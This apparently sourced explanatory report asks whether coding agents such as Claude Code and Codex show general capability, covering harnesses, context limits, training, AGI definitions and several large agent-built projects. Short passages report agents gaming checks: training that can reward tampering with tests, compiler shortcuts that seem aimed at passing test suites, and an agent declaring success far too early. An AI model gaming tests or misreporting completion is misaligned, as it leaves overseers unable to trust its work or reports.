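# Do coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex show general capability on real software codebases?

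## How coding agents work on a large codebase

A coding agent is a language model running in a loop with tools to read files, edit code, run commands and see the results. Earlier programming assistants completed the line or block a developer was typing, while a coding agent takes on a whole task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and may work on it for hours with little direction. Two of the most widely used are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A codebase, or repository, is all the source code, tests, configuration and change history of one software project. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026), customers use the product on codebases of several million lines, some of them decades old. Some people take success on such projects as proof that AI is already general, while others think software is unusually well suited to AI.

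Use of coding agents has spread quickly. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for traces that agents leave, such as configuration files and co-author lines. They estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% of the projects had adopted an agent by February 2026. The estimate counts any use, however slight, and misses developers who switch the traces off. OpenAI reported in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers. According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026.

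### From bug report to pull request

Suppose a company sells accounting software with a twelve-year-old codebase of 1.1 million lines. A customer in New Zealand complains that invoices issued early on the first day of a month appear in the previous month's report. An engineer pastes the complaint into a coding agent and asks for a fix.

The agent searches the files for phrases such as "monthly report", gets forty matches and opens the four that look relevant. One contains a function that works out which month an invoice belongs to. The function uses UTC, the international reference time, so it places an invoice from early morning on 1 March in Auckland in February. The agent writes a short plan to convert each invoice's time to the customer's local time before picking the month. It edits the function and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check the software's behaviour.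 Two fail, and the error messages show that the tax export calls the same function and needs UTC. The agent reverses its edit, puts the conversion in the report code alone, adds a test with an Auckland invoice and runs all the tests again.

This time all the tests pass, and the agent opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others review before they enter the main code. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes in, can accept it, reject it or ask for more work. The engineer could also have stepped in earlier. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying results, which the user can interrupt at any point. Correcting or redirecting the agent is called an intervention. When someone reports that an agent "did" a task, the number of interventions it needed matters a good deal.

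### The model and the harness

A language model takes in text (and often images) and produces text. It can't open a file or run a test, so the harness does that. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and permissions. Bolin (2026), who helps build the Codex harness at OpenAI, describes how this works in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something, such as a search command. If it's a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. One user request can involve hundreds of these rounds.

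In the invoice example, the model picked the search terms, identified the problem with UTC, wrote the plan and the code, and worked out why two tests had failed. The harness ran the searches, saved the edits, ran the tests and returned the errors to the model. It also controls which commands need a person's approval.

The loop normally ends when the model sends a message with no tool call, even if the task isn't finished. Anthropic's *Best practices* therefore advises users to supply a check that returns a pass or a fail, since otherwise they have to notice every mistake themselves. Claude Code can enforce the check by running a script whenever the model tries to stop and making it continue if the script fails. After blocking eight attempts in a row, Claude Code lets the model stop anyway.

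Sources disagree on whether the model or the harness matters more. Anthropic, in its guide to large codebases, says the harness determines performance more than the model alone does, while Robbes and colleagues call the model the biggest contributor. A September 2025 newsletter article, Interconnects' *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress*, has two examples that favour the harness. Three products using the same Claude model felt very different to its author, and Codex, already running a new model, improved at once when the author updated the software around it. These are one user's impressions of products that are now old, but they are a reason to treat any test result as applying to a particular combination of model and harness.

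### Why size matters

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are pieces of words. The user's messages, every file the agent opens, every command's output and the model's own replies all have to fit in it. A rough estimate shows the difficulty. At about 10 tokens a line, an illustrative figure that varies with the programming language and the style of the code, the accounting software comes to

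1,100,000 lines × 10 tokens = 11,000,000 tokens.

A window of one million tokens holds about a tenth of that (1 ÷ 11, or 9%), before the agent has done any work.

Context windows in late 2026 usually hold one million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives that figure for all four models in its current line-up: Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. A product can set a lower limit than its model allows. In July 2026, during a surge in demand, OpenAI cut the window in Codex from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, according to 董's Chinese-language report *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. A 272,000-token window would hold about 2.5% of the accounting software.

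Anthropic warns in *Best practices* that a model's performance falls as its context window fills, and that it may lose track of earlier instructions or make more mistakes. Fixing the invoice bug required only a handful of the codebase's thousands of files, so most of the difficulty was in finding them.

No engineer holds 1.1 million lines in mind either, but one who has spent five years on the project remembers roughly where things are and what went wrong last time. A new Claude Code session starts with an empty conversation. The harness can load notes from earlier sessions, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first.

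### How agents cope, and what they lose

The main remedy is search. Some tools index the whole codebase in advance and retrieve passages from the index. Anthropic argues that on a busy project such an index falls behind and may return a function the team renamed two weeks ago. Claude Code instead searches the current files, much as a programmer would, but it needs some idea of where to look. A search for a common function name can return thousands of matches, and reading them uses up the context window. Teams can reduce this problem by connecting a language server, which traces each use of a function to the right definition instead of matching text. An agent can also miss relevant code that contains none of the search terms. In the invoice example, only the tests led the agent to the tax export.

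Long tasks fill the context window even when the search goes well, and the harness then compacts the conversation by replacing it with something shorter. Claude Code uses a summary that keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may drop detailed instructions from early on. If the engineer said at the start "don't touch the tax export", the summary could omit that instruction in the third hour. In Codex, Bolin explains, OpenAI's servers now return a shorter list of items. One item preserves some of the model's understanding of the conversation, but it is encrypted, so the user can't read it to check what was kept.

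An agent can also hand part of the job to a sub-agent, a separate instance with its own context window. The sub-agent might read sixty files on how the software handles dates and return a page of findings. This keeps the files from filling the main agent's context window, but the main agent receives only the page. If the sub-agent missed an exception in one of those files, the main agent has no sign of it.

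Instruction files preserve knowledge that the agent would otherwise lose between sessions. They are plain text files in the repository, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the harness loads them at the start of a session. They describe how to build the project, which tests to run and what style to follow. Large projects often have one short file in the top folder and others in subfolders, which the harness loads when the agent reaches those subfolders.

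*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) surveyed 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found at least one of the two instruction files in 26.3% of them. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), the share was 59.6%. The median set of instructions was 818 words long. About half the sets included an instruction to verify work before declaring it done, and about half had rules on writing tests. Of the files with rules on how to describe a pull request, 27.2% called for a test plan or other evidence of checking. These figures on content are approximate, because language models sorted the statements and a human check agreed with them on a statement's subject only about half the time.

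Most of the instructions (74.0%) gave no reason. An agent told to "store all times in UTC" without a reason can't tell whether a customer's monthly report is a fair exception. Anthropic says that Claude ignores parts of an instruction file that is too long. Files also go out of date. A rule that limited an older model to changing one file at a time can stop a newer model from making a coordinated change it would handle well. Zarzycki describes the controlled studies so far as mixed, so it is still unclear whether the files help at all.

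### What the work takes beyond writing code

Robbes and colleagues cite a study by Kumar and colleagues, who watched 19 developers work with an agent in the code editor Cursor. The main barrier was that the agent lacked project-specific knowledge, much of it unwritten, and results improved when the developers supplied it. Work on a mature codebase involves a lot of this knowledge, and the invoice bug involves most kinds of it.

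- Unwritten conventions. Everyone on the team may know that date conversions belong in one shared module, though no document records it. A fix placed elsewhere works, and a maintainer sends it back.
- Old design decisions. Somebody chose UTC for the tax export years ago, perhaps because a tax authority required it. The code shows the choice and seldom the reason.
- Compatibility. Other companies' programs may read the monthly report and rely on its present behaviour, including the part that the New Zealand customer calls a bug.
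- Review. Somebody has to understand the change well enough to take responsibility for it, so a small, well-explained change is worth more than a sprawling one that does the same thing.
- Requirements nobody wrote down. Should last year's reports change as well? An accountant would probably say no, because the customer has already filed them. The bug report doesn't mention it, and no test covers it.

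Agents can do some of the review. Anthropic suggests giving the finished change to a fresh sub-agent that sees only the change and the criteria for judging it, not the reasoning behind it. It adds that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. A second agent is also no more likely than the first to know about last year's tax filings. Some users worry about such gaps. In a ZDNET survey of 138 people who volunteered their views, 14 called human review non-negotiable and six warned of code that runs and looks correct but is wrong, according to News Anyway.

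### How models learn this work

Language models first learn from vast amounts of text, including public code. Developers then improve them as agents through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score determines which behaviour becomes more likely. Software suits this method because a computer can check the results of many tasks quickly by running tests. A typical exercise uses a real repository from just before someone fixed a bug. The model gets the bug report and a set of tools, and makes, say, eight separate attempts. The training system runs tests on each result and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If two attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so in a simple version of the method the passing attempts count as 0.75 better than average and the failing ones as 0.25 worse. The system then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices in the better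 attempts more likely, and repeats this over a great many tasks. This reinforces habits that lead to passing results, such as searching the codebase or recovering from a failed test, without anyone having to demonstrate them. The ability to check results automatically is also the basis for the argument that coding is a special case. However, the score covers only what the tests check, so a fix that passes every test but silently rewrites last year's reports earns the same 1 as a fix that leaves them alone. Training can even reward tampering with the tests if the set-up allows it, and some projects guard against that in daily use. In Zarzycki's census, 4.9% of the files with rules on writing tests forbade the agent to weaken a test to make it pass.

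## What general capability could mean for a coding agent

People who argue over whether coding agents are "general" often have different abilities in mind. General capability is ability that holds across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human general capability, though definitions vary widely. Four senses of "general" matter here: breadth, novelty, autonomy and reliability. Someone impressed that an agent worked through the night on a codebase is talking about autonomy. A critic who replies that the same agent would be lost in an obscure programming language is talking about novelty, so both may be right.

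### Breadth, novelty, autonomy and reliability

Breadth is the variety of tasks an agent can do. A coding agent would show it by succeeding at different kinds of work, such as fixing bugs, designing features, speeding up slow code and reviewing other people's changes, in several programming languages and types of software. A thousand repairs like the one to the invoice report would be weak evidence of breadth.

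A task is novel if it is unlike the training data, which is hard to establish even when the code is private. The model has probably never seen the accounting company's code, but time zone mistakes are common and public code contains many fixes for them. An in-house programming language with no public examples would be a better test. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) sets a stricter standard, which distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers. If the developers trained a model on thousands of bug-fixing exercises, a fresh bug is new only to the model.

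Autonomy is the ability to work for a long time without help. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) describes this as directed autonomy, meaning how much a system can accomplish once someone has told it what to do. On a codebase, the natural evidence is the length of the task and the number of interventions, but both can mislead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can change while the model and tools stay the same, so an agent may run for eight hours partly because its settings never make it stop. Fewer interventions aren't always better, either. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, count knowing when to ask for help among the abilities a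 general system needs. An agent that asked the engineer whether last year's invoice reports should change would be better than one that guessed, even though it would need one more reply.

Reliability means succeeding most of the time. One accepted pull request can't distinguish an agent that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 40% of the time and got lucky. Repeating the same task gives better evidence, preferably with the request reworded. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times and also paraphrasing the instructions and making tools fail. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still gave different results when the same request was reworded. The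 tasks were general research and airline customer service, so the figures don't carry over directly to codebases. The paper also points out that a human who reviews the code makes up for some unreliability, which helps explain how coding assistants spread so widely. Without that review, an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks has about a 35% chance of getting ten independent tasks right in a row (0.9^10).

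### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, of which 60 are of familiar kinds and 40 are of unfamiliar kinds. Two agents take it.

| | Familiar tasks solved (of 60) | Unfamiliar tasks solved (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Agent B | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Two hypothetical agents take a test in which 60% of the tasks are familiar. Agent A solves 60% of every kind of task, while Agent B solves all the familiar tasks and no others. Both score 60%, but A is far more general. B would score 100% on a test with only familiar tasks and 0% on one with only unfamiliar tasks, while A would score 60% on either. An agent's overall score can therefore depend on the mix of tasks, which the test's designers choose.

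B is more consistent, though. Suppose A has a 60% chance of solving every task, while B always solves the familiar ones and always fails the rest. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. A scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04, and B scores 1, the maximum, because its repeated attempts at a task always have the same result. A company that could tell the two kinds of task apart might well prefer B, but often it can't. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use if its weak spots are difficult to find.

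The comparison also assumes that the unfamiliar tasks are no harder than the familiar ones. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) shows why this matters, using two agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. It defines generality as solving the whole range of tasks up to some level of difficulty. By that definition, the more general agent is the one that gets zero on two of the tasks, because it does well on easy items and fails on hard ones. The other agent looks more general because it gets something on every task, but it is patchy at every level of difficulty and misses one kind of problem altogether.

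Their formula can reverse the ranking of A and B. Let difficulty run from 0 to 1. Let C be the area under the curve of success rate against difficulty, and M the same area with each point weighted by its difficulty. The spread of an agent's successes is √(2M − C²), and a smaller spread means greater generality. If the 40 unfamiliar tasks are also the 40 hardest, B succeeds at every task up to difficulty 0.6 and fails the rest. Then C = 0.6 and M = 0.18, so B's spread is √(0.36 − 0.36) = 0, which is perfect generality. A succeeds 60% of the time at every difficulty, so C = 0.6, M = 0.3 and its spread is √(0.6 − 0.36) = 0.49.

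So a fair test of novelty needs familiar and unfamiliar tasks of similar difficulty. It also needs separate results for each kind, because with difficulty matched, B would also solve 60% at every level, and the formula alone would rate the two agents the same.

### What the main definitions imply

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and how much practice it had. Developers can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data, so on this view skill alone, such as a long record of fixed bugs, is weak evidence that a coding agent is intelligent. Better evidence would be how quickly the agent became useful in an unfamiliar codebase, given the same documents and the same few examples as a newly hired engineer.

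Chollet's own tests use puzzles instead of code. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI system into small games without instructions, and it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Each level is scored as (human actions ÷ AI actions)², so a system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In March 2026 every leading model that the organisers tested scored below 1%. Chollet said at the time that a rapid rise would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged 13.3% on the 25 public games, according to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, defines AGI along Chollet's lines, as the ability to learn any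 skill that people can, as efficiently as they do. But a score on these games doesn't show how fast a model learns a codebase. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, warns that tests of this family may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, rate AI systems on performance and generality. The performance levels run from "Emerging" through "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (90th) and "Virtuoso" (99th) to "Superhuman". Generality is either narrow or general, and a general system earns a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they judged leading language models Competent at simple coding but Emerging overall. An agent could therefore rise to Virtuoso at software without changing its general rating. They also require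 some reliability, saying that a model that writes code but isn't reliably correct falls short.

The scheme has no list of tasks and no threshold for "most", so two people can apply it to the same agent and disagree. A choice between narrow and general is also crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts this criticism from *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), which proposes five grades of generality instead. On a graded scale, an agent that handles most software work and a fair amount of other office work can fall between narrow and general.

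*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and zero for storing long-term memories. Programming isn't one of the ten abilities, so success on a codebase counts only as indirect evidence of abilities like reasoning and working memory.

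Hendrycks and colleagues also describe loading an entire codebase into the context window as a "contortion" that uses a large working memory to compensate for the lack of a lasting one, and they warn that such workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. Morris and colleagues would object that an agent should be judged by its results, not its mechanisms. If it fixes the bug, it makes no difference whether it remembered the code or reread it. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect the workaround to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, so an agent's work on one project over several months would be better evidence than a series of separate fixes.

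*A Definition of AGI* (2025) advises against relying on the total score, because a system with no long-term memory could still reach 90%. The total also depends on how the scores are combined, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares several ways of averaging them. With a geometric mean, a single zero makes the total zero, so GPT-5 would fall from 57% to 0%.

All these definitions leave open whether the ability belongs to the model or to the model with its harness. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up to the Google DeepMind levels, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing the whole system, though they admit that this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. ARC Prize instead keeps custom harnesses off its official leaderboard. A harness can change the score a lot. GPT-5.6-sol averaged 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games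 by itself and reached 85.1% inside the harness that *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* describes. In an earlier test that The Decoder reports, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Testing the whole system is right for a company deciding whether to use Claude Code, but a claim about general ability also depends on whether people had to build the harness around the task.

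Many people use a simpler test: could they hire the system and leave it to work things out? *2026: This is AGI*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and holds that coding agents already qualify. Its main example is a recruiting agent that searches for candidates, abandons leads that go nowhere and drafts an email to one person after 31 minutes. This test is close to what an employer cares about, and it covers all four senses of generality. But it doesn't specify how well the system must do to pass. The example ends before we learn whether the candidate was any good, and Sequoia concedes that agents still fail. A commenter on the online post *AGI is Here* suggests a firmer standard, a remote worker who can do most white-collar tasks at least as well as a junior employee, which would require a coding agent to work outside the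 codebase.

### Two inferences to keep apart

The claim that an agent must be generally intelligent because it rebuilt a company's payments system relies on two separate inferences, first from success on some codebases to ability across software, and then from ability across software to ability in general.

Whether we can generalize from some codebases to all software depends on how those codebases were sampled. The ones we hear about may use popular languages and have good tests and engineers who chose suitable tasks. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by seeing an unrepresentative sample of cases. More evidence from software can correct it if that evidence includes failures and neglected projects.

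Evidence from software alone can't establish that a coding agent has general ability, so tests outside software have to decide the matter. Chollet uses chess to explain why. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general abilities to learn it, but a chess program can play better without having any. Similarly, an engineer who maintains a large codebase could probably learn to plan a budget, but we know that from experience with people, not machines. The argument shows only that coding skill doesn't prove general ability in a machine, not that the ability is absent. The comparison with a chess program is also limited, because the model in a coding agent learned from text on a huge range of subjects before it practised on code.

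### Better than a quiz, worse than it looks

Work on a codebase is still much better evidence of general capability than a quiz. A quiz has short, separate questions, and the answers may be in the training data. Work like the invoice fix combines several skills over many steps, so an early mistake can ruin the later ones, and a bad fix gives customers the wrong report. Morris and colleagues want tests of AGI to use real tasks that people value, even when those are hard to score, and software maintenance is such a task.

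Yet software also suits a language model unusually well. Nearly everything in a codebase is text, which these models take in directly. Burnell and colleagues note that this can be easier than reading, because the model doesn't have to recognize letters and words by sight. Feedback is also fast, since tests can expose a mistake within minutes. A manager, by contrast, may wait a year to find out whether a new hire has worked out, and may never know whether another candidate would have been better. Another commenter on *AGI is Here* expects agents to struggle most in abstract areas with bad feedback. Software has some problems like that too. No test could determine whether the agent should leave last year's reports alone, so how it handles that question is better evidence of general ability than the passing tests are.

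## The case that coding agents are already general

Most people who call coding agents general argue from work they have seen agents do. Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, investors at Sequoia Capital, wrote in January 2026 that "AGI is here, now" and named coding agents as the first example. Within weeks, supporters could also point to a web browser, a C compiler and a million-line product that agents had built. The strength of this evidence depends on what the agents were given to work from and what people did for them.

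### The argument

Grady and Huang think that figuring things out takes knowledge, reasoning and iteration. The knowledge comes from pre-training, a model's first round of learning from text. Reasoning improved in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a model that spends longer on a problem before answering. Iteration means trying something, seeing what went wrong and trying again, and they credit it to the coding agents that improved sharply at the end of 2025. They write that generally intelligent people can work for hours "figuring out what to do next without being told", and that agents now can too.

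The two are open about being investors, and they wrote the essay to encourage founders to build companies around agents. Their firm funds start-ups, so it gains if people believe this. They say that people can already "hire" models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude, and that more examples are on the way in medicine, law, recruiting and chip design. Their list gives only product names and job titles, and doesn't show how well the agents do the jobs. They estimate that agents at the time could work reliably for about 30 minutes. They are confident partly because they expected the length of tasks agents could handle to double about every seven months.

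A programmer named Gordon made a similar case on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. *AGI is Here* asks whether an AI can reason in new ways, plan actions nobody has planned before, and achieve goals, including some it sets itself, and whether it is "flexible enough to meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". Gordon finds it hard to deny that the new models can do the first three. As for flexibility, the models can't make a peanut butter sandwich, but Gordon blames their harnesses and expects that a few weeks' work and some advances in robotics would fix that. Gordon calls the result "minimum viable AGI", just general enough to deserve the name. When a reader complained that the post gave no examples, Gordon replied that most people could see the point for themselves. Gordon later told another commenter that the post wasn't an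 attempt at a rigorous argument about what counts as AGI.

Miessler (2025), in *Claude Code is the Biggest AI Development Since ChatGPT*, put even more weight on the harness, crediting Claude Code's success to its scaffolding (another word for the harness) rather than to a smarter model. Miessler calls the product "proto-AGI" that "just needs more scaffolding, tools, and long-term memory" to replace an average knowledge worker. On this view, the remaining work is "wiring and plumbing" and requires no new theoretical advance.

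Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Coding agents have broad knowledge, can reason with it and can correct their own mistakes over many steps.
2. These abilities let them complete large software projects that used to need skilled people.
3. The abilities aren't specific to software. When agents fail at other work, they mostly lack tools, memory or access, which engineers can add without a better model.
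4. An AI that can do most intellectual work once it has the right tools is general.

The case depends mostly on the claim that the agents' abilities carry over to other work. Building every program anyone asked for wouldn't settle that claim. The large effect of a harness on the ARC-AGI-3 scores, described in the last section, gives it some support. But unless supporters say beforehand which harness should be enough, they can blame the harness for any failure.

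Part of the dispute is about memory, which Miessler treats as something engineers can add. A commenter on *AGI is Here* replies that the inability to keep learning is a flaw in how these models work, which might take six months or six years to fix. Another suspects that agents that update their own notes already have a weak form of continual learning. Nobody in the thread ran tests, but one reader who had seen Claude Opus 4 plan well when coding, then flounder on tasks slightly outside it, concluded that its planning skill was narrow.

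### A C compiler for $20,000

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, as well as several large databases and the game *Doom*, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. The computing cost just under $20,000, not counting Carlini's own time.

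Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but spent most of the effort on the agents' environment, especially on finding good test suites, watching for mistakes and adding tests to catch them. When agents began to break old features each time they added new ones, Carlini built a system that checked every change. Carlini also set the goals and some of the design, such as how the compiler should represent a program while optimizing it, but left the details to Claude.

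With hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different failure, but compiling Linux was a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of Linux's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the result worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If not, the script could give some of them back to GCC and try again. If one of 20 files had been compiled incorrectly, for example, halving the group each time would find it in at most five rounds. This let each agent fix a different bug, but it worked only because other people had already written a correct compiler.

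Carlini acknowledges that the new compiler's output runs more slowly than GCC's does with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Some code needed to start Linux on ordinary PC processors had to fit in 32 kilobytes, but Claude's version took more than 60, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. Carlini tried hard to remove several limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that already worked. These were the limits of a model from early 2026, and earlier Claude 4 models did worse when Carlini gave them the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large real program.

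*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) examines the code and its history. Lattner built Clang, one of the main C compilers in use, and now works at the AI software company Modular. Lattner found a coherent design across all parts of the system, most of it in place from the first major commit (a saved set of changes), and calls the project a milestone. Lattner also compares the design to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might build, sees "nothing novel" in it, and says Claude had in effect translated large parts of GCC and LLVM (the project that Clang belongs to) into Rust. The agents had no internet access, but they didn't need it to draw on code the model had seen in training.

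Some of the compiler's shortcuts seemed designed to pass the tests rather than to handle C programs in general. Lattner expected it to do badly on programs outside its test suite, and found support for that in its list of reported bugs. Still, fixing one failure after another for two weeks takes more than recall. The project is strong evidence that coding agents can work autonomously on a long task, but weak evidence that they can produce something new.

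### A browser that "kind of works"

In a larger project in January 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran hundreds of agents for close to a week. They wrote more than a million lines of a web browser, according to Lin in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Cursor's chief executive said that the browser "kind of works", according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. Cursor did not say what the project cost, but *Cursor is better at marketing than coding*, a summary of a critical opinion piece, estimates that the agents used 10 to 20 trillion tokens.

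Two days after the announcement, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that trying to build the browser produced 34 errors. None of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly, and Cursor had published neither build instructions nor a version known to work. embedding-shapes suspected that the browser had never worked.

That suspicion was too strong. Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, followed them and got a working window. Google's home page and Willison's own blog were legible and mostly correct, with some obvious glitches. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the team had let agents save code containing small errors, because demanding perfect code every time brought the system to a halt. At its peak the system made about 1,000 commits an hour, so 100 commits could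 be as little as six minutes' work. But Lin also says that such a system needs a separate, regularly repaired version for release, and Cursor announced the browser without one.

The phrase "from scratch" also needs qualifying. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, learned from an interview with Lin that the agents had copies of the official web standards, which describe in detail how a browser should behave. They could also compare screenshots of their pages with reference images. They used existing software libraries for jobs such as drawing graphics and arranging parts of a page, which Lin hadn't intended but hadn't ruled out. JavaScript, the language behind most interactive pages, wasn't working at the time. Software Improvement Group, a firm that assesses software quality, quotes a blogger who found that the agents' planning documents used two existing browsers, Servo and Chromium,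 as guides.

Goldman's headline says the agents worked "with no human help". This is accurate for the week-long run, since Lin's system gave nobody a way to redirect the agents once they started. Most of the human help came between runs. Lin first asked a single agent, Claude Opus 4.5, to build a browser, and it lost track of the work and declared success far too early. The team then tried three ways of organizing many agents before settling on a fourth. In one of the first three, 20 agents claimed tasks through a shared file and got through only as much work as one to three would have. An early version of the browser also had a design that could never have grown into a full browser, which Lin blames on the instructions. Each time, people worked out what had gone wrong and changed the harness or the instructions.

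embedding-shapes then built a browser too, with one Codex agent and close human direction. It took three days and 20,000 lines, and Willison found that it displayed a blog page well apart from a missing image. By then Cursor's had reached about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many. The two browsers don't have the same features, but the comparison shows how little the number of lines says about what an agent has achieved. It also suggests that a person who steers can replace a great deal of agent labour.

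### A million lines at OpenAI

Unlike the compiler and the browser, OpenAI's project had no detailed public standard to follow. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that built an internal product in five months under the rule that people would write no code. Codex wrote about a million lines, including the tests and documentation, starting from an empty repository in August 2025. Three engineers, later seven, directed it through roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product, some daily. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but no second team built the product by hand for comparison, and OpenAI doesn't report the cost.

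The engineers still decided what to build, turned users' feedback into conditions a feature had to meet, and checked the results. They also divided each part of the product into fixed layers, with automatic checks on which layers could depend on which. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including bad ones, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". Later the team wrote its standards into the repository and had agents find and fix code that didn't meet them. People no longer had to review every change. By the end, Codex could take a bug report, reproduce the fault, record a video of it, fix it and merge the change, asking a person only when a decision needed judgement.

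This is the best early showcase of an agent's ability to build something nobody had specified in advance. It is also the hardest to check, because the product is internal and outsiders haven't inspected the code as they did with the compiler and the browser. Lopopolo warns against assuming that Codex could do the same in another repository without similar investment, and doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over years. A commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, describes harnesses as an attempt to write down what experienced developers know, and adds that they "can only go so far".

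### Rewriting Bun

None of these projects required agents to take over a codebase that people had built and were already using. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the strongest example of that, which came later in 2026. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes related tools, such as a package manager and a test runner. Sumner, its creator, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work of moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025.

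The Zig code was 535,496 lines long. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner divided the rewrite into four parts with 16 agents on each, and barred them from running slow commands. The agents finished a first version in about two days, with two critical reviews of every commit. None of it compiled, and Claude took another 12 hours to fix about 1,600 compiler errors. Willison reports that the work up to the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's customer prices.

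The agents then had to make the new version behave like the old one. Sumner had warned there was "a very high chance" of throwing all the code away, but within days the code passed 99.8% of Bun's existing tests on one version of Linux, according to *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*. When the team merged it, Sumner said it passed the tests on every platform and fixed some memory leaks. In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz counted 276 merges in the pull request from branches where agents did specialized jobs, such as repairing unreliable tests or speeding up the code. In 27 of those merges, agents removed "unsafe" code, in which Rust relaxes its usual protection against memory errors. That mattered because Sumner had started the project to stop Bun crashing.

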